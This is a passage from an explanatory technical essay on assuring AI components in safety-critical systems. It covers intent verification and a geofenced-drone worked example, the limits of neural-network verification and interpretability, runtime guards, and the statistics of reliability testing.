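# Runtime verification as a way to assure AI components that cannot be understood directly

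## What is intent verification, and what does it contribute to assurance?

Intent verification means showing that the behaviour engineers have defined for a system satisfies its requirements in all circumstances covered by the stated assumptions. It is a central part of the traditional way of getting safety-critical systems approved, such as flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems. Before such a system enters service, its builders show that its design has the properties on which safety depends, in every circumstance they expect it to meet. Runtime verification instead checks, while a system is operating, whether its behaviour has a required property. Engineers have taken an interest in it as a way to use AI components safely within larger systems. The behaviour of an AI component comes from training on data, or from a general-purpose model, rather than from a design that somebody worked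 out step by step.

### The vocabulary of dependability

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will fail in a stated harmful way no more often than a stated bound. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives one failure in a million demands as an example of such a bound. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, have spent their careers on critical software. Much AI research makes components more reliable, which they welcome, but they don't count it as assurance until somebody can justify a claim that failures will stay below a specific rate. Risk is usually taken as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so for a fixed severity, a bound on frequency is also a bound on risk.

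In standard terminology, a failure is a departure from the behaviour that people specified or expected, and a fault is its cause, such as a broken part or a design mistake. A fault leads to a failure through an error, which is an incorrect value in the system's internal state. In *DesCert*, a project on certifying new software, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) give a missing check in a program as a typical fault. Suppose a program lacks a check to reject absurd altitude readings. The fault can go unnoticed for years until a sensor sends a bad reading, the program stores it as the aircraft's altitude (an error), and the autopilot dives (a failure).

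A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of harm. Shankar and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a dangerous event caused by a failure. The wider definition is safer to use, because some of the worst accidents happen when components that all work as required interact in a way nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby list Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 among accidents where such interactions played a part.

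They sort the remedies into three strategies, using a simple model in which a system is either all right, in error, or in one of two failed states, safe and unsafe:

- Fault avoidance keeps the system from entering the error state at all, through very careful engineering.
- Fault tolerance detects an error and returns the system to a good state before the error becomes a failure.
- Failure management and resilience deal with failures that happen anyway. Failure management steers the system into a safe failure, as when a faulty train comes to a halt. Resilience is recovery after an unsafe one, perhaps with changes to the signalling after a crash.

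Conventional safety engineering relies mainly on fault avoidance, uses fault tolerance mostly for hardware failures, and treats resilience as a last resort. Intent verification is a form of fault avoidance because it aims to find mistakes in the design before anyone depends on that design. Runtime verification is a form of fault tolerance, and it can work only where the safety requirements are clear enough for a machine to detect when something has gone wrong.

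### From hazards to a working system

The conventional process begins with hazard analysis. Analysts examine the planned system and its surroundings, including its operators, for circumstances that could lead to harm. For an airliner's autopilot, one such circumstance is the nose pitching down without a command. A common method, HAZOP, prompts analysts to ask what might happen if an output is late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding "is a lie" and "is biased". When the analysts find a hazard, the designers try to remove or reduce it, but the change may introduce new hazards, so the analysts repeat the process several times. For example, if the designers add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay, the analysts must consider what happens when that system fails.

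Engineers use the hazard analysis to write requirements, which state what the system must bring about or prevent in the world, but not how. An autopilot's requirements might include keeping the aircraft within some range of its chosen altitude, which concerns the aircraft and the air rather than the software. Engineers then validate the requirements by arguing that a system that met them would eliminate or adequately reduce every hazard. This takes skill and judgement, because nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete.

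Next, the engineers write a specification, which defines how the system will behave to meet its requirements. They also design an architecture, which divides the system into components to limit how far a fault can spread and to keep the most critical parts few and simple. Finally, they implement the specification in hardware and code. Any of these later stages can reveal a new hazard that requires the engineers to revisit the requirements.

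The record of civil aviation suggests that validating safety requirements is harder than verifying a system against them. Bloomfield and Rushby report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the specification and implementation against the safety requirements. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation, often involving mistakes in the underlying hazard analysis or description of the environment. Their example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involving MCAS, a system that could push the nose down. Its developers did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Verification would not have caught this because it takes the requirements as given.

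### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the assurance work that remains after requirements validation into three verification tasks. They call this work verification because, unlike validation, it could in principle be perfectly accurate.

- Intent: the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification.
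- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable impact.

The first two depend on properties of the architecture and on assumptions about the environment. Innocuity matters because real software contains a lot that nobody asked for. For example, a programmer who needs a few trigonometric functions may install a whole library, and somebody must then show that the rest of it does no harm.

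This division comes from the Overarching Properties, a proposal for how US regulators might approve software and equipment for civil aircraft. The defining account is a NASA memorandum, *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), which traces the properties to a workshop that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored in December 2015. The participants wanted a small set of properties that would together be enough to justify approving a product. By comparison, DO-178C, the existing standard for airborne software, has about 71 objectives. In Holloway's informal version, the three properties are that a product should be specified properly, do the right things and do no wrong things.

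The memorandum is not official guidance, and Holloway acknowledges that the sufficiency of the three properties is an assumption nobody has yet conclusively demonstrated. But in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway describe the properties as a new expression of principles that aviation and other industries already follow.

Holloway uses "intent" differently from Bloomfield and Rushby, and the difference matters for the argument about AI. The Overarching Properties avoid the words "requirements" and "specification" because readers would bring their own definitions. Intent in Holloway's sense compares the "defined intended behavior", a written record, with the "desired behavior", which is what the stakeholders collectively understand they need. His typical example of the written record is a set of requirements, so for him Intent comes down to getting the requirements right.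 For Bloomfield and Rushby, the requirements are validated beforehand, and intent verification then compares a specification with those written requirements. It can be possible to prove that two precise documents agree, but nobody can prove that a document matches what is in people's heads. From here on, "intent verification" means the comparison between a specification and written requirements.

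### An aircraft that must stay inside its fence

A small unmanned aircraft, for example, must never leave a permitted volume of airspace, whose limits engineers call a geofence. In *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues at NASA identify the hazard as a breach of these limits and class its severity as potentially catastrophic. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues list a pilot's mistake, lost position data, a failed autopilot and a broken radio link as possible causes. They also describe a test in August 2010 in which an unmanned helicopter, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, stopped responding to commands and entered the protected airspace around Washington.

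In *SAFEGUARD*, Dill, Young and Hayhurst simplify the requirement by noting that losing an aircraft with nobody aboard is not in itself a catastrophe. The danger is to other aircraft and to people and property on the ground, so if the permitted volume lies over empty fields, safety mostly depends on keeping the aircraft inside it. The requirement can therefore be that the aircraft's true position is inside the permitted volume at every moment of the flight. It does not need to cover whether the aircraft completes its mission or survives.

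Now suppose the aircraft has a conventional autopilot, and consider a single straight wall of the fence. The numbers below are only illustrative.

**Specification.** Whenever a position fix puts the aircraft 60 metres or less from the wall, the autopilot commands full airspeed, 15 metres per second, directly away from the wall. It holds that command until a fix shows more than 60 metres.

**Assumptions.** The wind never exceeds 10 metres per second, and the aircraft's airspeed never exceeds 15 metres per second. No position fix is wrong by more than 5 metres. The aircraft is flying away from the wall at full airspeed within 2 seconds of the last fix that showed it more than 60 metres from the wall. Those 2 seconds include the wait for the next fix and the time to turn. A fix at the start of the flight shows the aircraft more than 60 metres from the wall.

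The requirement concerns the true position and the specification concerns the measured one, and intent verification has to close the gap between them. At the last fix that showed more than 60 metres, the aircraft was truly more than 55 metres from the wall. In the next 2 seconds its own airspeed and the wind can carry it towards the wall at no more than 25 metres per second, so it covers at most 50 metres and still has more than 5 in hand. From then on it is flying away at 15 metres per second through air that moves against it at 10 at most, so it gains at least 5 metres every second. It never reaches the wall. In general, for a trigger distance d, a navigation error e, an airspeed v, a wind speed w and a response time t, the argument goes through if

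d ≥ e + (v + w) × t, and v > w.

A few lines of reasoning apply to an infinite number of possible flights, whatever the mission, the aircraft's heading or the changes in wind, provided everything stays within the stated limits. This is possible because the specification is a short rule that a person can reason about.

This protection depends on the assumption about wind speed. If the wind blew at 14 metres per second, the aircraft could travel 58 metres towards the wall in those 2 seconds, which may put it 3 metres outside. The fault would lie in the broken assumption, since every component, including the autopilot, would have worked as specified.

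The specification fails when there is a second wall. If the two walls meet at a sharp angle, flying directly away from one brings the aircraft closer to the other. The 60-metre rule was written for one wall and doesn't cover an aircraft near both. An autopilot that implemented the rule perfectly would be correct, in the sense of meeting its specification, but would still fly out of its fence. An engineer attempting the proof for the whole volume, with its corners, floor and ceiling, would get stuck here and have to change the design, perhaps by banning sharp corners or having the aircraft head for a safe point in the interior. A major purpose of intent verification is to find such mistakes before anyone writes the code.

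The other two tasks, correctness and innocuity, remain. Correctness means showing that the code computes the distance and issues the command as specified in the rule, within the allowed time. Innocuity concerns functions the rule doesn't require. For example, the autopilot might have come with a return-home function that flies in a straight line to the take-off point. If the permitted volume has a notch in it, that line could pass outside the volume.

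### The assurance case

An assurance case records this reasoning so that others can examine it. It is an organised set of claims, evidence and arguments that justifies confidence in a system, and it extends the older "safety case" to other properties, such as security. The top-level claim describes the system's behaviour, for instance that the aircraft will leave its permitted volume no more often than a stated bound. Arguments break this claim into smaller and smaller claims until each rests on evidence such as measurements, test results or a proof.

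For the geofenced aircraft, one branch would contain the claim that the requirement deals with the hazard, and another the claim that the specification meets the requirement, supported by the distance argument. Further branches would cover the code and the unused functions. The assumptions also need evidence. Weather records and a limit on when the aircraft may fly would support the assumption about wind, trials of the navigation unit would support the 5 metres, and flight tests would support the 2 seconds.

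Intent verification supports the top claim by showing that, if the requirement is sound, the aircraft can escape only if an assumption breaks, the implementation departs from the specification or some extra function interferes. Engineers have established ways of investigating each of these. Without intent verification, somebody would have to estimate directly how often the aircraft will escape.

An assurance case can also be bad. Shankar and colleagues describe the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in September 2006, which killed all fourteen people aboard. Fuel had leaked near the air-to-air refuelling system and touched an exposed part of a duct carrying very hot air. The aircraft had a safety case, drawn up only a few years earlier, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss. Shankar and colleagues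 think the case drew attention away from a simple rule, that fuel and sources of ignition must not meet outside the engine. They recommend favouring designs whose arguments are easy to attack, so that a sceptical reviewer can check each step separately.

### When the steering is learned

Suppose a designer now replaces the autopilot's steering with a neural network trained to fly in simulation. The network takes in the same position fixes and issues the same kinds of command. The hazard, the requirement, its validation and the assumptions about wind and navigation error all stay the same. Intent verification is the step now in question, because there is no longer a short rule from which to prove that the aircraft always turns back in time.

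The 60-metre rule could remain the specification, in which case whether the network follows it would be a question of correctness. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby mark both the specification and its verification as difficult for AI. Either way, the link between what the component does and what the requirement demands is missing. The same gap has appeared in practice. Daw and Holloway's collection of case studies includes a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The team established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about how representative the data were.

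The requirement on the aircraft, however, is still just as precise. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* uses this same requirement, that a learned autopilot must stay within a geofence, as an example of a property that a monitor can check in flight.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when nobody can show in advance that an AI component will meet its requirements in all circumstances, a conventionally engineered guard can check the critical properties in the circumstances that arise and intervene when a check fails. They argue that if engineers can assure the guard, they can make a strong claim about the whole system while assuming very little about the AI inside it.

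## Why can intent verification not cover all circumstances for most AI components?

The case for guards depends on a negative claim, that intent verification is infeasible for most AI components. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody understands most of these components in enough detail, and that the components are also likely to lack specifications. With its steps written out, the argument is:

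1. Intent verification makes a claim about every circumstance that the stated assumptions allow.
2. Engineers can establish such a claim only if they have a specification precise enough to reason from.
3. They also need reasons why the component will behave as specified.
4. Most AI components come with neither.
5. Mathematical proofs about neural networks exist, but they cover narrow properties and do not make up for what is missing.
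6. So for most AI components, intent verification is infeasible.

Intent and correctness are hard to separate in a learned component, because where nobody has written a rule, the trained network is the only definition of the behaviour.

### Every circumstance within the assumptions

The distance argument for the geofenced aircraft covered every heading and every gust within the stated limits, and a single flight that broke the rule would have refuted it. A learned component that is correct in most cases can still fail often. Suppose a steering network turns back correctly from 99.99% of the positions near the wall. This figure doesn't account for how often the aircraft visits each position, and the network's own steering might carry it to one of the bad positions on every flight. Unless somebody knows where the bad positions are, the figure gives no bound on how often the aircraft will escape.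 Engineers could fly the aircraft and count the escapes, but for very low failure rates this would take far too long.

The demand is softer than it looks in one respect, which is that engineers choose the assumptions. They can forbid flying in strong wind, and then the proof need not cover strong wind. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, show what the resulting claim looks like for a car with automated emergency braking. Let S be the set of situations that count as safe, and let EB(S) be the situations that can result when the car starts in S and the emergency braking acts. The braking is safe if

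EB(S) ⊆ S,

which means that it never takes the car out of the safe set. The geofence argument has the same form, with S as the positions from which the aircraft can still turn back in time.

Proving this requires writing down S. S takes one line for an aircraft near a straight wall, but Rueß and Burton doubt that anyone can write it down for city traffic. They call such surroundings an open context, where nobody can define the desired behaviour for every possible set of conditions. The designers don't know some of these conditions, and others arise only after the system is in use.

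This difficulty comes from the task, not from machine learning. Rueß and Burton separate problems that belong to a task from problems that belong to a technique, and an open context belongs to the task. A conventional program for driving through a city would face it too. It mainly affects AI components because of the tasks people use them for. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using machine learning in a safety-critical application, one of which is that nobody can program the function by hand.

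### What counts as a pedestrian?

A clear example of a missing specification comes from a working group with members from Airbus, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and other firms. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) try to specify a component that detects pedestrians. They start with the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs, whom a car must not hit either. Changing "pedestrian" to "person" includes them, but then "person" needs a definition, and the dictionary offers "human". Each definition replaces one undefined word with another, and none uses terms that a machine could check.

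A longer definition would not help much. The component receives an image, which is an array of numbers for brightness and colour, so its specification would have to separate the arrays that show a person from those that don't. It would have to include somebody half hidden by a parked van, a child in a dinosaur costume and a man lying in the road, but exclude statues and the life-size model in an advertisement on the side of a bus. Delseny and colleagues describe a semantic gap between the concept in the specification and the data available to the system. They point out that any non-mathematical definition is somewhat ambiguous, but that the ambiguity is worst in the areas where machine learning does well. The 60-metre rule for the aircraft had no such gap, because both the rule and the autopilot's input were in metres.

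People also disagree about individual cases. Bensalem and colleagues describe the Bayes error, the part of the error rate that no classifier could remove. It is above zero when, for instance, people label the same image differently. A complete specification would have to settle these cases as well.

Training data can serve as the specification, but it gives the right answer only for the images it contains, and a car on the road will encounter others. Bensalem and colleagues report the slogan "data is the new specification", and Delseny and colleagues accept that in some cases data may be the only way to specify the intended function. To cover every circumstance, somebody would have to show that the dataset represents everything the car will encounter. Delseny and colleagues conclude that for image analysis nobody can guarantee this in advance, although it is possible to detect some cases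 where a dataset is not representative.

A dataset can also contain patterns that nobody intended. In a well-known example, a classifier learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If the training images had been the whole specification, this behavior would have been correct, because the snow gave the right answers for those images.

Engineers can write partial specifications, such as a maximum error rate, which Bensalem and colleagues consider relatively straightforward for object detection. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a richer kind, called a contract. A contract lists the conditions under which a perception component should work, such as sensor quality and weather, and the properties its output should have. The component might have to give a measure of uncertainty for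 each detected object, and it would have to report "unknown" when the conditions do not hold.

Designers of the other components can use a contract to learn what they may rely on, but Zheng and colleagues are clear that a contract is not a guarantee by itself. Suppose a contract requires that 99% of reported pedestrians be within a metre of where the component places them. This requirement is precise, but it refers to real pedestrians, and neither the network's weights nor the pixels define where those are. Although engineers could derive the aircraft's safe distance, they cannot derive that the component meets this contract on all journeys. They can only measure whether it does so on a set of recorded journeys.

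It is still clear that the car as a whole must not run people over, and hazard analysis can start from that requirement. But nobody can write the specification for the component that detects people.

### Training supplies weights, not reasons

Even with a good specification, engineers would need reasons to believe that the component follows it. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring that output closer to the right answers on the training examples. A network may have millions or billions of weights. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the hope is that a system that works on the training examples will also work on similar ones, but no strong methods exist to guarantee this.

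Anyone with the network's weights can calculate exactly what it will do with a particular input. But the calculation has to be repeated for each new input, and a list of results does not explain why the network acts as it does. The proof for the conventional autopilot covered all flights because it could use the reason the aircraft turns, which is that the measured distance has fallen to 60 metres.

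Developers can influence what a network learns by choosing its training data, but this gives them only weak control. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that makes decisions about people. Its developers might delete race from the training data to prevent racial bias, but the network might then find a substitute, such as postcode. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assigning race at random during training may work better.

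Replacing the weights with readable rules would not be enough either, because assurance needs an argument about the rules as a whole. In the 1980s, programmers built "expert systems" out of explicit rules that any specialist could read. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that individually reasonable rules could still be inconsistent or incomplete together, and the system then gave faulty output.

Mechanistic interpretability is the most direct attempt to recover reasons from weights. Researchers in this field try to work out what computation a trained network carries out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes two well-studied successes in language models. The first is the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. The second explains how a model completes sentences such as "After Anna and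 Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". Researchers traced this ability to parts that detect the repeated name, parts that suppress it and parts that copy the remaining one.

Researchers can test an explanation of this kind with activation patching. They run the model on two different inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. According to the review, this gives strong causal evidence but takes a lot of computation, and faster methods give more approximate conclusions. Most of the detailed analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks.

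AI may speed up this work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents explain circuits, the groups of parts that together produce a behaviour. Their benchmark has 84 partly artificial circuits with notes on the function of 163 components. For each component, the agent observes its activity, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening. The method also worked in a case study of an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained language model. The researchers call the agents promising but identify reliable validation as the key obstacle. This obstacle is serious for assurance, because a fluent but wrong explanation could do more damage than admitting ignorance.

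A more basic problem is that interpretability research usually shows that a mechanism exists, whereas intent verification requires proof that the system always behaves as intended. Suppose researchers found a group of units in the aircraft's steering network that responds to a nearby wall by turning the aircraft away. To prove that the aircraft always turns away, they would also have to show that nothing else in the network can override this mechanism, at any position and heading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another review, warns that an analysis may find a genuine causal pathway without identifying all the others that contribute to the same behaviour. Most current methods for finding circuits also explain how a model produces a single token (a word or part of a word), while complex behaviour unfolds over long outputs. Validating a mechanism also does not automatically give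 researchers reliable control over the behaviour.

In June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that work on linking learned concepts to groups of artificial neurons was still some way from providing the understanding that assurance requires. The reviews of 2026 support that judgement, but it reflects the current state of knowledge and could change with better methods.

### Proofs that need no understanding

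A proof may still be possible without such reasons, because it does not have to help a person understand why a property holds. If a computer can calculate from the weights that the property holds for every input in some range, the result is as certain as the distance argument for the aircraft. Researchers have built tools that do this, in a field called neural network verification.

The property they study most is local robustness. A network is locally robust at a chosen image if changing each pixel by at most a small number ε never changes the network's answer. They study this because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to make a mistake. Some of these work outside the laboratory. Bloomfield and Rushby mention small images that cause a classifier to misread a traffic sign when they are stuck to it.

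A toy network is enough to show how a proof of local robustness works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are the brightness of two pixels. Both are 0.5 in the chosen image. Two internal units calculate

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and the network answers "pedestrian" whenever the margin m = 0.3 − a − b is above zero. For the chosen image m is 0.3, so the answer is "pedestrian". The claim to prove is that the answer stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 0.1.

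1. **Bound the inputs.** Each pixel is now somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. **Carry the bounds forward.** The difference x₁ − x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2, so a is between 0 and 0.2. The same is true of b.
3. **Bound the output.** If a and b were both 0.2, the margin would be −0.1 and the answer would change. The proof has failed so far, but only because the bounds are too loose. They ignore the fact that a and b can never both be above zero.
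4. **Split into cases.** If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then b is 0 and the margin is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then a is 0 and the margin is again at least 0.1. One of these cases must apply, so the answer is always "pedestrian".

These few steps cover infinitely many altered images. The leading tools work in broadly the same way, with much tighter bounds and better choices about where to split.

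The splitting makes the problem hard. Each internal unit of this kind has two cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Good bounds can rule out most combinations early, but this is not guaranteed. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete. In the worst case, every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

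Researchers have made a lot of progress since then, and they measure it at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) defines each problem as a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. The 2025 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds with case splitting.

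The 2025 Verification of Neural Networks Competition had 25 sets of problems, ranging from aircraft collision avoidance networks with about 300 internal units each to VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with roughly 138 million weights. Several teams entered their tools for the VGG-16 problems. Some properties of a large network can still be proved, because the difficulty also depends on how much of the input may vary. Bensalem and colleagues observed in 2023 that verification methods could handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of changing inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists results for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. For many of these problems, only one tool has a recorded proof, which took about a second.

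These tools are still far from covering the components designers most want to use. Kaulen and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem. Bloomfield and Rushby note that robustness guarantees have not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector. Zheng and colleagues see severe scaling problems in applying formal verification directly to large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and some newer robots.

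### Robustness is not accurate perception

The main limitation, which faster tools would not remove, is that robustness is the wrong property to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby say they want assurance of accurate perception, and a network can be perfectly robust without perceiving anything. For example, a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image has no adversarial examples.

The proof for the toy network did not depend on the image showing a pedestrian. If the image had shown a bollard, the same steps would have proved that the network keeps calling the bollard a pedestrian. Local robustness compares the network's answers with its answer to the original image, so a person has to determine whether that original answer was right.

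The proof also covers only a small neighbourhood around each test image. If a tool proves robustness around 100 images, the images from tomorrow's journey will almost certainly lie outside all 100 neighbourhoods. When a pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change by far more than the small ε in a typical robustness claim.

Intent verification would have to prove that the network outputs "pedestrian" for exactly those images that show one. No tool can prove this, however fast, because nobody can give it a definition of those images. The missing specification is therefore a more fundamental limit than the size of the network.

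### The exceptions

Bloomfield and Rushby say "most" AI components, and there are exceptions. The best known are experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had already computed a very large table of the best advice for each situation, and they trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. Each network takes five inputs, including the distance and direction to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice.

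Katz and colleagues could state safety properties for these networks. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. This property covers a whole range of distances, speeds and angles, rather than a neighbourhood around one example, and a tool can check all of it. This is possible because the property is written in the same physical quantities that the network takes as inputs. The table also defines the desired behaviour throughout. The specification is closed, meaning that it contains no open-ended concept, such as "pedestrian", that someone would have to interpret.

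The aircraft with the learned steering could be another exception. If its network is small and takes only position fixes as input, engineers could use a tool to try to prove that the network commands full speed away from the wall whenever the fix is 60 metres or less. They could also try to verify the network and the aircraft's motion together. Kaulen and colleagues describe a tool, CORA, that can do this for systems such as a car that must keep a safe distance over some period.

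Such a proof would still depend on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves, and on the flight computer running the network as the mathematics assumes. The second condition may not hold. At VNN-COMP 2025, some tools reported counterexamples with outputs that differed from those the standard software calculated for the same inputs. The organisers discarded the reported outputs and recalculated them.

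These exceptions weaken the case for guards less than they might seem to. A proof about a component needs a property written in quantities that the system can measure, and engineers can usually build a guard from such a property too. For the geofence, a conventional distance check is simpler than a proof about a network, and engineers do not have to redo it when they retrain the network. One advantage of a proof is that a component proven never to break the rule never needs a guard to intervene.

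### Safe AI or safe use of AI?

Specialists differ on how to respond to these difficulties. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, distinguish between making an AI component safe and designing the system so that its safety does not depend on the component. They favour the second approach wherever it is available. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, use the same distinction but go further. They consider "aligning" opaque AI systems, or making them reliably pursue what people want, an intractable problem, and urge engineers to stop trying and instead design systems that use AI safely.

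In their longer work, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of how much credit an assurance case gives to the AI component's own good behaviour. A pure "dependability" approach gives it none, and a pure "trustworthiness" approach gives it full credit. They compare the dependability end with an older practice in critical systems, where engineers built protection around commercial software that they had to use but whose quality they couldn't establish.

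The best argument for this approach is that engineers can treat the AI component as a black box, which avoids the problems of the missing specification and the missing reasons.

Winther and Fredriksen add that trying to make the component safe tends to make it less useful, because designers may have to limit themselves to techniques they know how to assure, or restrict what the component can learn. If another part of the system ensures safety, designers can make the component as capable as possible and let it keep learning in use. Their example is a car in which AI handles the cruise control while a conventional system prevents collisions. If the AI makes a mistake, the collision system intervenes. The passengers have an uncomfortable ride, but this is a failure of reliability rather than safety, and reliability usually needs less rigorous assurance.

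The example also shows a weakness in the argument. To keep the car in its lane without AI, Winther and Fredriksen suggest an antenna cable under the road surface, which few roads have. To avoid collisions, they propose radar or laser sensors with simple rules, but these may not recognise every hazard. If the guard needs AI to perceive its surroundings, safety still depends on AI. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this and say that many systems need both perspectives.

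Bloomfield and Rushby say that for many of the tasks people give general-purpose language models, it is not easy to specify a correct result or to check for one. Defenders of the trustworthiness approach can argue that where nobody can write the check, a better component may be the only improvement available. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that making a component better does not assure it. They also criticise much of the work on trustworthiness for failing to assess realistically how bad the harms could be and how much confidence would be needed to rule them out.

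Bensalem and colleagues take a middle position. They agree that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for learned components, but they still want a guarantee about the component, and propose a statistical one. Its subject is the probability that the network N fails on a random input:

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × O(x).

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. O(x) is the probability of meeting x in operation, f(x) is the true answer, and the bracket is 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right. This requires less than intent verification, because nobody has to define "pedestrian" as long as people can label the images in a sample. But it assumes that each input has a true answer and that somebody knows how often each kind of input occurs, and the result has to come from testing.

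*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal on the other side, which is to prove that AI systems are safe using three elements. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic.

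The case for a proof is strongest where a failure would be irreversible, because a guard that reacts to the first signs of trouble might act too late to prevent the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby partly accept this, saying that resilience does not directly apply to systems that are too important to fail. A proof would also put the assumptions in writing, where critics could challenge them one at a time.

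Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals speculative. The difficulties with pedestrians and large networks give that view some support, because nobody can yet supply any of the three ingredients for an open environment. A world model for a self-driving car would have to connect camera images with people, and the safety specification would have to cover situations that its writers had not thought of. The verifier would have to work on networks well beyond what current tools can handle.

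Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI reply to the last of these objections that the proof need not be about the network. An AI system could produce a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small conventional program could check the proof without anyone understanding how the AI found it. Zheng and colleagues similarly propose using foundation models as assistants, with an independent check of their output wherever somebody can formally specify what is correct. But each proof covers only one plan, in the situation for which the AI produced it. The system would have to check a new proof each time it acted, which makes this a form of runtime verification. The two sides therefore largely agree about the mechanism in this version of the proposal, but they still disagree about how much of the world anyone can describe accurately enough to check a plan against it.

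## Why can testing not fill the gap?

No feasible amount of testing could show that the most critical systems fail as rarely as they must. Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby observe that after a major failure, the press and the public usually complain that nobody tested the system enough. Testing does let engineers estimate how often an AI component will fail without defining "pedestrian" or explaining a network's weights. They run the component for a long time and count its harmful failures.

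### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target comes from aviation. Regulators require a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights for a modern type, averaging about 90 minutes each. The failure rate must therefore be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

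The target is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If one system on each aircraft just meets the target, there is about a 10% chance that these systems will cause at least one catastrophic failure in that time. Each aircraft has many such systems, so the total risk to the fleet is higher.

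For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby start from about 40,000 deaths a year on US roads, or a little over 10 per billion miles. A tenfold improvement would be about one death per billion miles. They doubt the public would accept that rate, and quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although about 3,200 people die on German roads now. If driverless cars have to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, their target is about as strict as the one for aircraft, or stricter.

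### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a component has run for n hours without failing. How likely is it to survive another m hours? Assume that it fails at a constant but unknown rate of r per hour, so its chance of surviving any t hours is e^(−rt). Also assume a flat prior, meaning that the engineers consider every value of r equally likely before the test.

1. A component with failure rate r passes the test with probability e^(−rn). Passing therefore makes high rates less plausible, and the engineers' belief about r now has the density n e^(−rn). The factor n makes the total probability 1.
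2. A component with failure rate r survives the next m hours with probability e^(−rm).
3. Averaging this over all values of r gives the answer:

∫ n e^(−rn) e^(−rm) dr = n / (n + m), with r running from 0 to infinity.

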